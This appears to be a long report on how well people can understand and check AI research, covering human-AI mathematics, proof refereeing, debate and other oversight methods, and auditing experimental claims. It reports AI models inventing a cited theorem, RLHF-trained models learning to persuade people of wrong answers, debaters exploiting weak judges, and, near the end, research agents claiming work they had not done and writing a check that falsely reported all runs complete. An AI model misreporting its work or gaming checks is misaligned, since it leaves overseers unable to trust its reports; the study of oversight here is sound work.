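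People also rescued stuck tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't separate cases where the agent would have failed without help, in which the team did better than the AI alone, from cases where the person only confirmed what the agent was about to do, in which it didn't.

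AI may also be taking on more of the work of coming up with ideas. OpenAI's researchers told interviewers that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about the first stage of training. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

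Google DeepMind reported in October, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. It found no significant overall speed-up in its AI progress. The 88 per cent figure counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person half wrote, so it measures how often people are involved, not how much they add.

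Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains another measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. This share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself.

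These percentages aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted successful tasks, Google DeepMind counted code changes, and Anthropic weighted its work by how long it would take people. None of the companies reported what their AI systems would achieve without researchers.

An outside estimate has the same limitation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if METR is right, its estimate compares people who have AI with people who had less of it, and doesn't cover AI working without people.

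### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

The best-documented team in mathematics is the one that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's note announcing the proof describes who did what, and by its account people contributed less as the work went on.

Alpöge had planned since student days to attempt the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might be needed. Alpöge started with a simpler setting, where mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis, and saw how two very different ideas, one of them new, combined there to give a much easier proof. Alpöge also recognised an argument in one of OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, then identified the corresponding situation for whole numbers and steered Claude towards it.

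From that point, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested imitating those zeros with a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, which Alpöge describes as one of tens of such moments. The later steps also relied on highly symmetric functions on large groups, a subject in which Alpöge admits having little expertise.

The note's timeline, which Claude compiled from their records, starts with a first construction on 6 October, about six weeks before the release. Alpöge says the descriptions of the parts in which Claude was the expert paraphrase an AI-written summary and might make no sense.

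Alpöge therefore chose the problem, supplied much of the strategy and found the right setting, while Claude did most of the technical work and had some of the decisive ideas. Alpöge suspects, however, that some of this early guidance made the argument longer than it had to be. This is one participant's recollection, written at the end of an exhausting project by an employee of the company that makes Claude, but an employee has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little of the mathematics they had mastered.

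Nobody tested whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge, but an earlier result gives a partial comparison. In August 2026 Claude obtained a new result about the zeta function while working with a colleague of Alpöge's. Anthropic says the colleague mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going", which seems to have helped Claude get past its initial scepticism about making progress. Claude had other AI agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the finding again from scratch. Claude therefore got this result with hardly any mathematical help from a human, but the result falls far short of proving the Riemann hypothesis.

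The autumn's results follow a similar pattern. Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis after an OpenAI model had proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with a great deal of AI help, removed the outside force from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. In both cases the team that included experts got the stronger result. But these teams came second, so they could learn from the earlier work, and they may have had better models. The comparison is consistent with the idea that a strong mathematician still adds something, but it doesn't show how much.

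### Producing more and understanding more

These comparisons all measure what a team produces, but none measures whether the person in it understands the result, which matters at least as much for the comprehension gap.

The team of Alpöge and Claude is the clearest example of the difference. Alpöge released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. For now, Alpöge knows better than most readers where the strategy came from and why it might work, but can't yet explain the whole proof. A team can therefore have complementarity and still leave the comprehension gap as wide as an AI working alone would.

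Other teams separated the two jobs. After Claude's August result, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, examined the work to understand it, which the person sending encouragement had not needed to do. In the work on the fluid equations, Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent the most horrendous he had ever read. He and Alpöge checked it in Lean and later used OpenAI's Astra to help write up and audit their arguments. Buckmaster could follow the badly written proof because he is an expert on these equations, whereas Alpöge had to learn a new subject to follow the Riemann proof.

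Freestyle chess players could play a program's move without knowing why it was good, and it counted just as much. A researcher can likewise use a finished result without understanding it if nobody will build on it. But if other people want to extend the result, or use it in something that has to be safe, someone on the team has to be able to say where it would fail.

A study could directly measure how well the person on a team understands its result. After the team had finished, the researchers could take away the AI and ask the person to explain the result, adapt it to a slightly different problem and predict when it would fail. They could then compare ways of working by the person's understanding as well as the team's score. A way of working that produced somewhat less might be preferable if the person could pass such a test.

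Researchers' time would still set a limit. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. For more than two-thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reading what the agents had done would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be enough when an agent has spent most of the hour waiting for an experiment to finish, but reading all day would leave the researcher no time to think about what to try next.

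## Whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger system's errors

A researcher with ten minutes to check each hour of agent work has to judge many answers they couldn't have produced. They can still catch errors if a program can formally test the claim, or if another AI system shows them where to look. Formal tests work extremely well, but the evidence on arguments between AI systems is much weaker. In one 2026 experiment, reading such an argument raised people's accuracy from below chance to slightly above it.

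### When the answer key is wrong

Experts who set a test can get its answers wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists had supplied each problem with an answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The graders first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

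The graders found the errors because they rechecked the answers when Astra and the key disagreed. Anyone who trusted the key would have underestimated Astra. Rechecking only the disagreements could still miss a mistake that the model and the specialist shared. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a number nobody could guess, unless both got it from the same source. That could have happened here, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

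Similar faults have turned up in other expert-written exams. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. After reviewers repaired 29 questions and dropped one, the average score of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 61 to 87 per cent. An audit of physics questions from another expert-written exam rejected 98 of them, attributing 86 to faults in the exam, four to the grader and eight to the model.

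### What referees found in AI proofs

The physicists could compare numbers, but a judge of a proof has far more to read, and any line may contain an error. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a test of ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove a larger result) that they had proved but not published. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct, and that mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

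Referees had trouble partly because the models' mistakes didn't look like a person's. Some proofs overstated a published result they cited, or had a crucial error buried in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Howlett that nobody who understood the terms would make such mistakes. Referees usually take fluent technical language as a sign that the author knows the subject, so the fluency of these proofs misled them.

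For the next round, the organisers recruited 30 specialists, who graded 39 AI solutions at a two-day meeting, with at least two referees for each (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Many solutions handled routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. On one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. All three referees noticed. On another problem, referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma that the whole proof depended on.

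Good referees can therefore catch a strong system's errors, but these referees worked under unusually favourable conditions. The problems were in their own specialities, a person had already solved each one in at most eight pages, and the AI solutions were limited to 12 pages. Lauren Williams, another organiser, still called the grading "a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

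By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system that combines several companies' models, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Astra's ten answers cost $36. Thirty reviewers again met for two days, so checking about 45 solutions took 60 days of expert time, or more than a day for each.

This round gave negative marks for wrong proofs, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system that estimates its proof has probability *p* of being correct can expect 2*p* − 1 points, so it should submit only if *p* is above one half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory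 and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Such penalties save referees' time only if a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, submitted proofs with major errors for every problem.

### Interactive proofs

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak verifier can test a powerful but untrusted prover. Sometimes the prover can provide evidence that is easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a satisfying assignment. If an AI system claims that the conditions of a 3-SAT problem can all hold at once, it can list a value for every variable, and anyone can check each condition. If it claims that no choice of values works, it usually can't provide such short evidence.

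In an interactive proof, the verifier makes up for this by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 1,000 points are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks by coin toss, renumbers its points at random, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered copy could equally well have come from either, so even an infinitely powerful prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of a false claim surviving 20 such questions is less than one in a million.

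A verifier can also test a calculation too long to repeat, using a method called sumcheck that Fortnow and three colleagues published in the early 1990s. For example, the prover might claim that the four values of the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy* add up to 9 when *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* open, which gives 5*x* + 2.
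2. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and checks the total: 2 + 7 = 9.
3. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10, for which 5*x* + 2 is 52.
4. The verifier checks this against the original formula: *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 10 + 42 = 52.

A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different formula in step 1, such as 5*x* + 2.5, to pass step 2. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so if the verifier picks *x* from a million numbers, the false formula will almost certainly disagree with the true one at that point, and step 4 will expose it. Sumcheck saves no work with four values, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values to add, and the verifier would need only about 100 rounds. Adi Shamir soon extended this approach to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

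*Sable* (2026) applies sumcheck to a language model with 30.5 billion parameters. Proving that the model correctly processed 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 84.7 seconds, 41 times as long as the processing itself. Such a proof guarantees that the computation ran as specified, so a customer could confirm that a company had used the model it advertised, but the model's answer could still be false.

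Human verifiers sometimes make mistakes, so the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. In the network example, the check passes a false claim half the time. If the person also made a mistake in a tenth of the rounds, a false claim could pass up to 60 per cent of rounds and a true one would pass about 90 per cent. Requiring 20 passes in a row would reject most true claims. Asking 100 questions and accepting any claim that passed at least 75 would work better, giving the wrong verdict less than once in 500 times.

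### Reading only a few symbols of a proof

The prover and verifier don't need a conversation if the prover rewrites the proof in a suitable form. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, proved in 1992, shows that anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it so that a verifier needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If there is no correct proof, whatever the prover writes fails at least half the time, so a few repetitions expose it. These two properties are called completeness and soundness, and Moshkovitz looked for them in the test at the centre of the Unique Games proof.

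The rewriting spreads any error over the whole text. For example, the three-digit messages 101 and 100 differ only in the last digit. Each message is rewritten with one digit for every possible selection of positions. That digit is 1 if the message's digits in those positions add up to an odd number, and 0 if the sum is even.

| Positions selected | Entry for 101 | Entry for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
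| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

The messages differ in one of three places, but the tables differ in four of eight. If someone changed one digit of a 1,000-digit message, checking a random digit would reveal the change one time in 1,000, while checking a random table entry would reveal it half the time. The verifier can also test whether the prover filled in the table honestly, because the entry for positions 1 and 2 has to agree with the separate entries for 1 and for 2. This table would be far too long for a real proof, so the theorem also relies on more compact codes.

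Interactive proofs and the PCP theorem need a formal claim, one whose symbols follow fixed rules, so that a false claim has to break a rule somewhere. Nobody can formalize "this drug is safe" in this way, because the mistake may lie in a vague word or an unstated assumption. Where a complete formal proof exists, a Lean kernel can usually check all of it, so mathematicians have little need to sample parts of the proof. Neither sampling nor a kernel check explains the result.

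### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to apply this idea to ordinary questions. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides between them.

A debate between two AI systems could let a judge settle a question far too big for them to check alone. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a list of 1,048,576 numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves and points to one that is wrong. They keep splitting the wrong part in half, and after 20 rounds a single number is left, which the judge can look up. In an ordinary dispute, one system might claim that a study shows a treatment works, and the other might reply that the result depends on how the researchers counted patients who dropped out. The judge could then concentrate on that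 point. The hope is that it's harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

But the opponent can only point to the wrong half if they know which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how a dishonest debater could exploit this by dividing an argument into many claims, only one of them false, so that neither debater can find the false one. Its example, from the researcher Beth Barnes, is a dispute over whether a number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two 100-digit primes. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater can use a fast test, such as one based on Miller's, to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, so they can only guess which range is wrong. The judge can't distinguish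 this argument from a correct one, because neither debater can locate the mistake.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, the opponent might give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 per cent chance. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 claims were true would be 37 per cent, so the judge would have good reason to doubt the conclusion. The dishonest debater could object that an estimate was too low, but couldn't show this for any particular range without knowing where the factor was.

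This works only if a small change in the estimates doesn't overturn an honest argument. If the opponent gave each step of a correct argument with 1,000 essential steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument's estimated chance of being correct would also fall to 37 per cent. An argument from several independent kinds of evidence can survive slight doubt about every step, but a long mathematical proof usually can't, so mathematicians are better off checking it in the proof assistant Lean.

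A debate could also become too long for a person to follow, or depend on a lie too sophisticated for them to recognise. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises this objection and proposes that the AI systems work through their disagreement together, much as people do with a mediator, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a person catching the mistake. But if both systems miss the same error, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the person will be even less likely to notice.

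### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters in "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with a debate and 60 per cent without one.

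These judges had a big advantage because the debaters could quote the story and software marked which quotations were genuine. In "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested AI judges on questions with no hidden text. On those questions, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did not use a hidden text. The researchers asked 507 participants across five conditions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a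 debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. The researchers also tested AI judges on the same debates.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Person, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
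| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate clearly helped people, but the 16-point gain overstates how much, because the participants began below chance. A single reader of the debate scored less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The consultancy group also started ten points higher than the debate group, so the two ended only about nine points apart.

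The detailed results suggest ways to get more from human judges. When people were at least 85 per cent confident after the debate, they were right three times in four, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. An overseer could act on those and send the rest to someone with more time. Combining votes also helped, but letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

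Carro and colleagues put AI judges on panels and started some of them with a false belief. On three-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26 per cent of the time and a wrong one 18 per cent of the time. On panels that mixed models from different companies, these figures were roughly reversed. This fits Jeannot's warning about AI models that share a blind spot.

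### Training models to convince people

The debaters in these experiments argued for whichever answer they were given, but nobody had trained them on these judges' verdicts. Companies do train models on people's judgements, by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied the effect of this training in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024). People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading question or programming task was correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but were more convincing. People accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming tasks.

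Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded any answer that persuaded the raters, so a wrong answer that looked right received the same reward as a correct one. A weak judge may therefore do well in an experiment but do worse as developers train models on its verdicts.

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model and a much smaller verifier together on school mathematics problems. The strong model sometimes had a helpful role, writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes had to write wrong solutions that would fool it. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the correct solutions became clearer. People with little time also got better at judging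 the solutions the model wrote in its helpful role, although they had taken no part in the training.

The model trained to write clear solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. People also became worse at judging the deliberately misleading solutions, so the method produces convincing wrong solutions as well as clear correct ones. The tests used school problems, which are far simpler than the Riemann proof. Still, the result is encouraging for human understanding, because training against a small verifier also made the solutions easier for people to check.

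Researchers have begun to train models through debate, and Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but that debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less cheating for reward than a standard method in which an AI model rates the answers.

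### What happens as the gap grows

A judge who can supervise today's model may not be able to supervise the next one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system to estimate how fast oversight gets harder. They rated AI models with Elo scores, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 10 out of 11. Their four games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game.

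They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They calculated that, with an overall gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the hidden flaws and 9.4 per cent in the war game. The rates were even lower for stronger systems.

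A chain fails if any step fails, so a chain of five independent steps that each worked 90 per cent of the time would work only 59 per cent of the time. Shorter steps are individually safer, but the chain then needs more of them. The exact percentages depend on how well a few games represent real supervision, and the models of early 2025 are now out of date. The comparison between tasks is probably more reliable, and it suggests that finding a flaw someone has deliberately hidden in code is much harder than judging an open argument.

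### Testing judges without an answer key

All these experiments used tasks for which the researchers could tell who was right, because they needed to score the judge. They usually chose a judge who knew less than the model and scored the verdict against an answer that experts already had. This design is known as sandwiching, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces it to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It works while experts know more than the model. When they don't, a judge can lose marks for correctly siding with the model, as would have happened with the errors in the physics keys.

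Most of the debate experiments also had judges choose between two prepared answers, one of them correct, but a scientist reading an AI system's paper doesn't know whether any of the proposed explanations is right. The texts were short as well. The debates Carro and colleagues used had at most 600 words, while the quasi-Riemann paper has 199 pages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a protocol like debate in production, so there is no record of how well such protocols work in practice.

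AI reviewers offer some evidence on whether errors in new work can be caught, because experts can often confirm an error they hadn't found themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an AI checker, OSVerify, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), King and Worthington make a broader claim about peer review in the social sciences, that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. However, a better review doesn't necessarily find more of the errors.

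Confirmed errors don't show what a reviewer missed. When a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to prove a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer had posed in 2022, OSVerify found a major error in the draft. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. When several AI reviewers find no errors, they may therefore all have missed the same one.

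Researchers can estimate how often this happens by comparing a checker's findings with a list of known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built such a test from First Proof's referee reports, with 24 errors in 16 proofs. But the list contains only errors the referees noticed, so if a checker found a real error they had missed, the test could count it as a false alarm.

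Lean could supply a better answer key for testing judges. The Riemann proof contains thousands of intermediate statements that kernels have checked but few people understand. Researchers could alter some of them, keep the altered versions that Lean can prove false, and ask judges to tell the true statements from the false with the help of a debate or an AI reviewer. Nobody would need to understand the mathematics to mark the answers, so the test could include questions that today's experts can't answer. The test would cover only claims that someone can state in Lean, which leaves out most of what scientists want to know.

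## Auditing claims in the experimental sciences

A proof-checking kernel could check that a statistician had correctly calculated a drug's benefit from a table of patients, but not that the patients exist. Claims about a drug, a material or the climate depend on data, instruments, code and interpretation, and any of these can be faulty even when the logic is sound.

- **Data.** In "Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature" (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta found that about a fifth of genomics papers with gene lists in Excel contained corrupted names. The spreadsheet had turned genes such as SEPT2 into dates.
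- **Instruments.** In 2011 physicists in Italy timed neutrinos sent from Geneva and found them arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable.
- **Code.** In 2006 the biologist Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers on protein structures because a home-made program had swapped two columns of data.
- **Interpretation.** Women who took hormone therapy after the menopause had fewer heart attacks, and many doctors credited the hormones. A large randomised trial in 2002 found slightly more heart disease among women who got them. The women in the earlier studies had tended to be healthier to begin with.

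No single program could have caught all four mistakes. Scientists instead test what follows from a claim. Mo borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but its origin didn't matter once other evidence supported it. Scientists can likewise accept an AI system's conclusions without understanding its reasoning if the tests of those conclusions are good enough. Blind prediction is the best test, followed by replication and working devices.

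### Blind prediction

Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not published, or will soon measure. Competitors receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and predict its structure. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom.) If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, and in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4. Callaway (2020) reports in *Nature* that one of its predictions helped a German group solve a structure in half an hour after failing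 for a decade.

Competitors couldn't adjust their methods to fit the answers, which were unpublished, and they couldn't choose easy proteins or hide their failures. Biologists could therefore trust AlphaFold without knowing how it reached a prediction. This is the kind of track record that computational reliabilism requires. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the protein folds into it, so that scientific question remained open.

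A good contest record shows accuracy only on what the contest measured. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a family of receptors that many drugs act on. It found that AlphaFold 3, the successor, got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. Drug designers most need to know where those molecules sit. Laboratories can't check every prediction, because AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million structures and the public archive of measured ones holds roughly 250,000.

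Weather forecasts can be checked every day against outcomes that were unknown when they were made. "Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting" (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, an AI model trained on records from 1979 to 2017 and tested on later weather. It beat the leading physics-based system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. In February 2025 the European weather centre that runs that system began issuing AI forecasts alongside it. The forecasters had no full account of how the AI worked, but they could compare thousands of forecasts with the actual weather.

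This record is a weaker guide to weather unlike any in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data, and the retrained model badly underestimated such storms. When they removed those storms from only one ocean basin, however, the model could still forecast strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from the other basins. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that a physics-based model did better than leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

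An average score can hide this weakness. A model that forecasts 999 ordinary days correctly and misses one catastrophic storm is right 99.9 per cent of the time. To know in advance when its record doesn't apply, people need some idea of what the model relies on, or a second model that works differently.

### Replication and its cost

In the 2015 psychology project, 97 of the 100 original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 35 of those (36 per cent) were significant when repeated. If all the effects were real and as large as published, the replicators had expected about 89 to succeed. The effects they found averaged about half the original size. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because a real but smaller effect is easy to miss. Still, so many failures show that publication alone does little to guarantee a result.

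Replication is also slow and expensive. A cancer biology project that ended in 2021 planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After eight years and about $2 million, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, at about $40,000 per experiment. None of the original papers described a method fully enough for the replicators to repeat it without asking the authors.

By contrast, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) puts the cost of an AI-generated paper as low as $15. Those papers report computer experiments, which are much cheaper to repeat than work with cells or animals. But if AI systems start to propose laboratory findings at a similar price, scientists will be able to replicate only a small fraction of them. Repeating one $40,000 experiment from each of 80,000 papers, about the number of AI-related natural-science papers in 2024 or 2025, would cost $3.2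 billion.

A replication must also be independent enough to avoid the original mistake. The neutrino team repeated its measurement with shorter pulses and got the same faster-than-light speed, because the cable was still loose. A neighbouring experiment with its own timing equipment then found that the neutrinos travelled no faster than light. Similarly, an AI agent that reruns its own code will reproduce any bug in it.

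### Designs that looked impossible

If a device works when built, its design was good enough for that purpose, whether or not anyone can explain it. Quantum optics has the best-documented case of people learning from such designs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from the physicist Mario Krenn, who wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments with entangled photons (particles of light whose properties are linked). Melvin combined simulated versions of standard laboratory parts, largely at random, and kept useful combinations to build on.

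In March 2014 Krenn gave Melvin two crystals that each produce pairs of photons. He expected a limit of nine states, which he explains using colour. If the photons in a pair can be both red, both green or both blue, a pair has three possible states, and two pairs have 3 × 3 = 9. A week later Melvin had found an arrangement with ten states.

Krenn needed a few days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand how this was possible. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In Melvin's arrangement, all the photons came from one crystal or the other, nothing about them revealed which, and that uncertainty supplied the extra state. Melvin had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement.

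The wider consequences took longer:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | Melvin finds the "impossible" design within a week |
| A few days later | Krenn and Zeilinger understand it |
| 2017 | Krenn and colleagues publish a general account of the technique |
| 2023 | Laboratories observe related effects for the first time |

Krenn's group noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists can now translate a question about photons into one about networks, answer it there and translate the answer back.

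Melvin's other designs also reached the laboratory. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) counts about a dozen new experiments from this approach. The original paper, *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015), calls the techniques "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable". Krenn could understand the surprising design so fast probably because every part was familiar and obeyed known physics, and only the arrangement was new. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) notes that people can often interpret the results of such a search because it assembles separate parts rather than just adjusting thousands of continuous settings. A drug or material proposed by a large neural network may be harder to break down into parts that people can interpret.

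A working device can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained an AI controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists running the reactor had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists asked the researchers never to use that strategy again, so the researchers retrained the controller without those coils. The first controller was a success if judged only by the plasma, but people who understood the reactor could see that the controller might eventually break it.

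### Finished-looking papers from AI agents

AI agents can now do a whole computational study, from the experiments to the finished paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, for a total of 15 studies that would follow up on their own papers and that nobody had yet done. Nine AI agents attempted each study and submitted a paper with its code and logs. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check.

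| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Individual integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Six others | 0 each | 54–67% |

The most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that did not match the records (85), and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). In one case, an agent planned to test four methods in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a program that used this faulty schedule to check for missing runs, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

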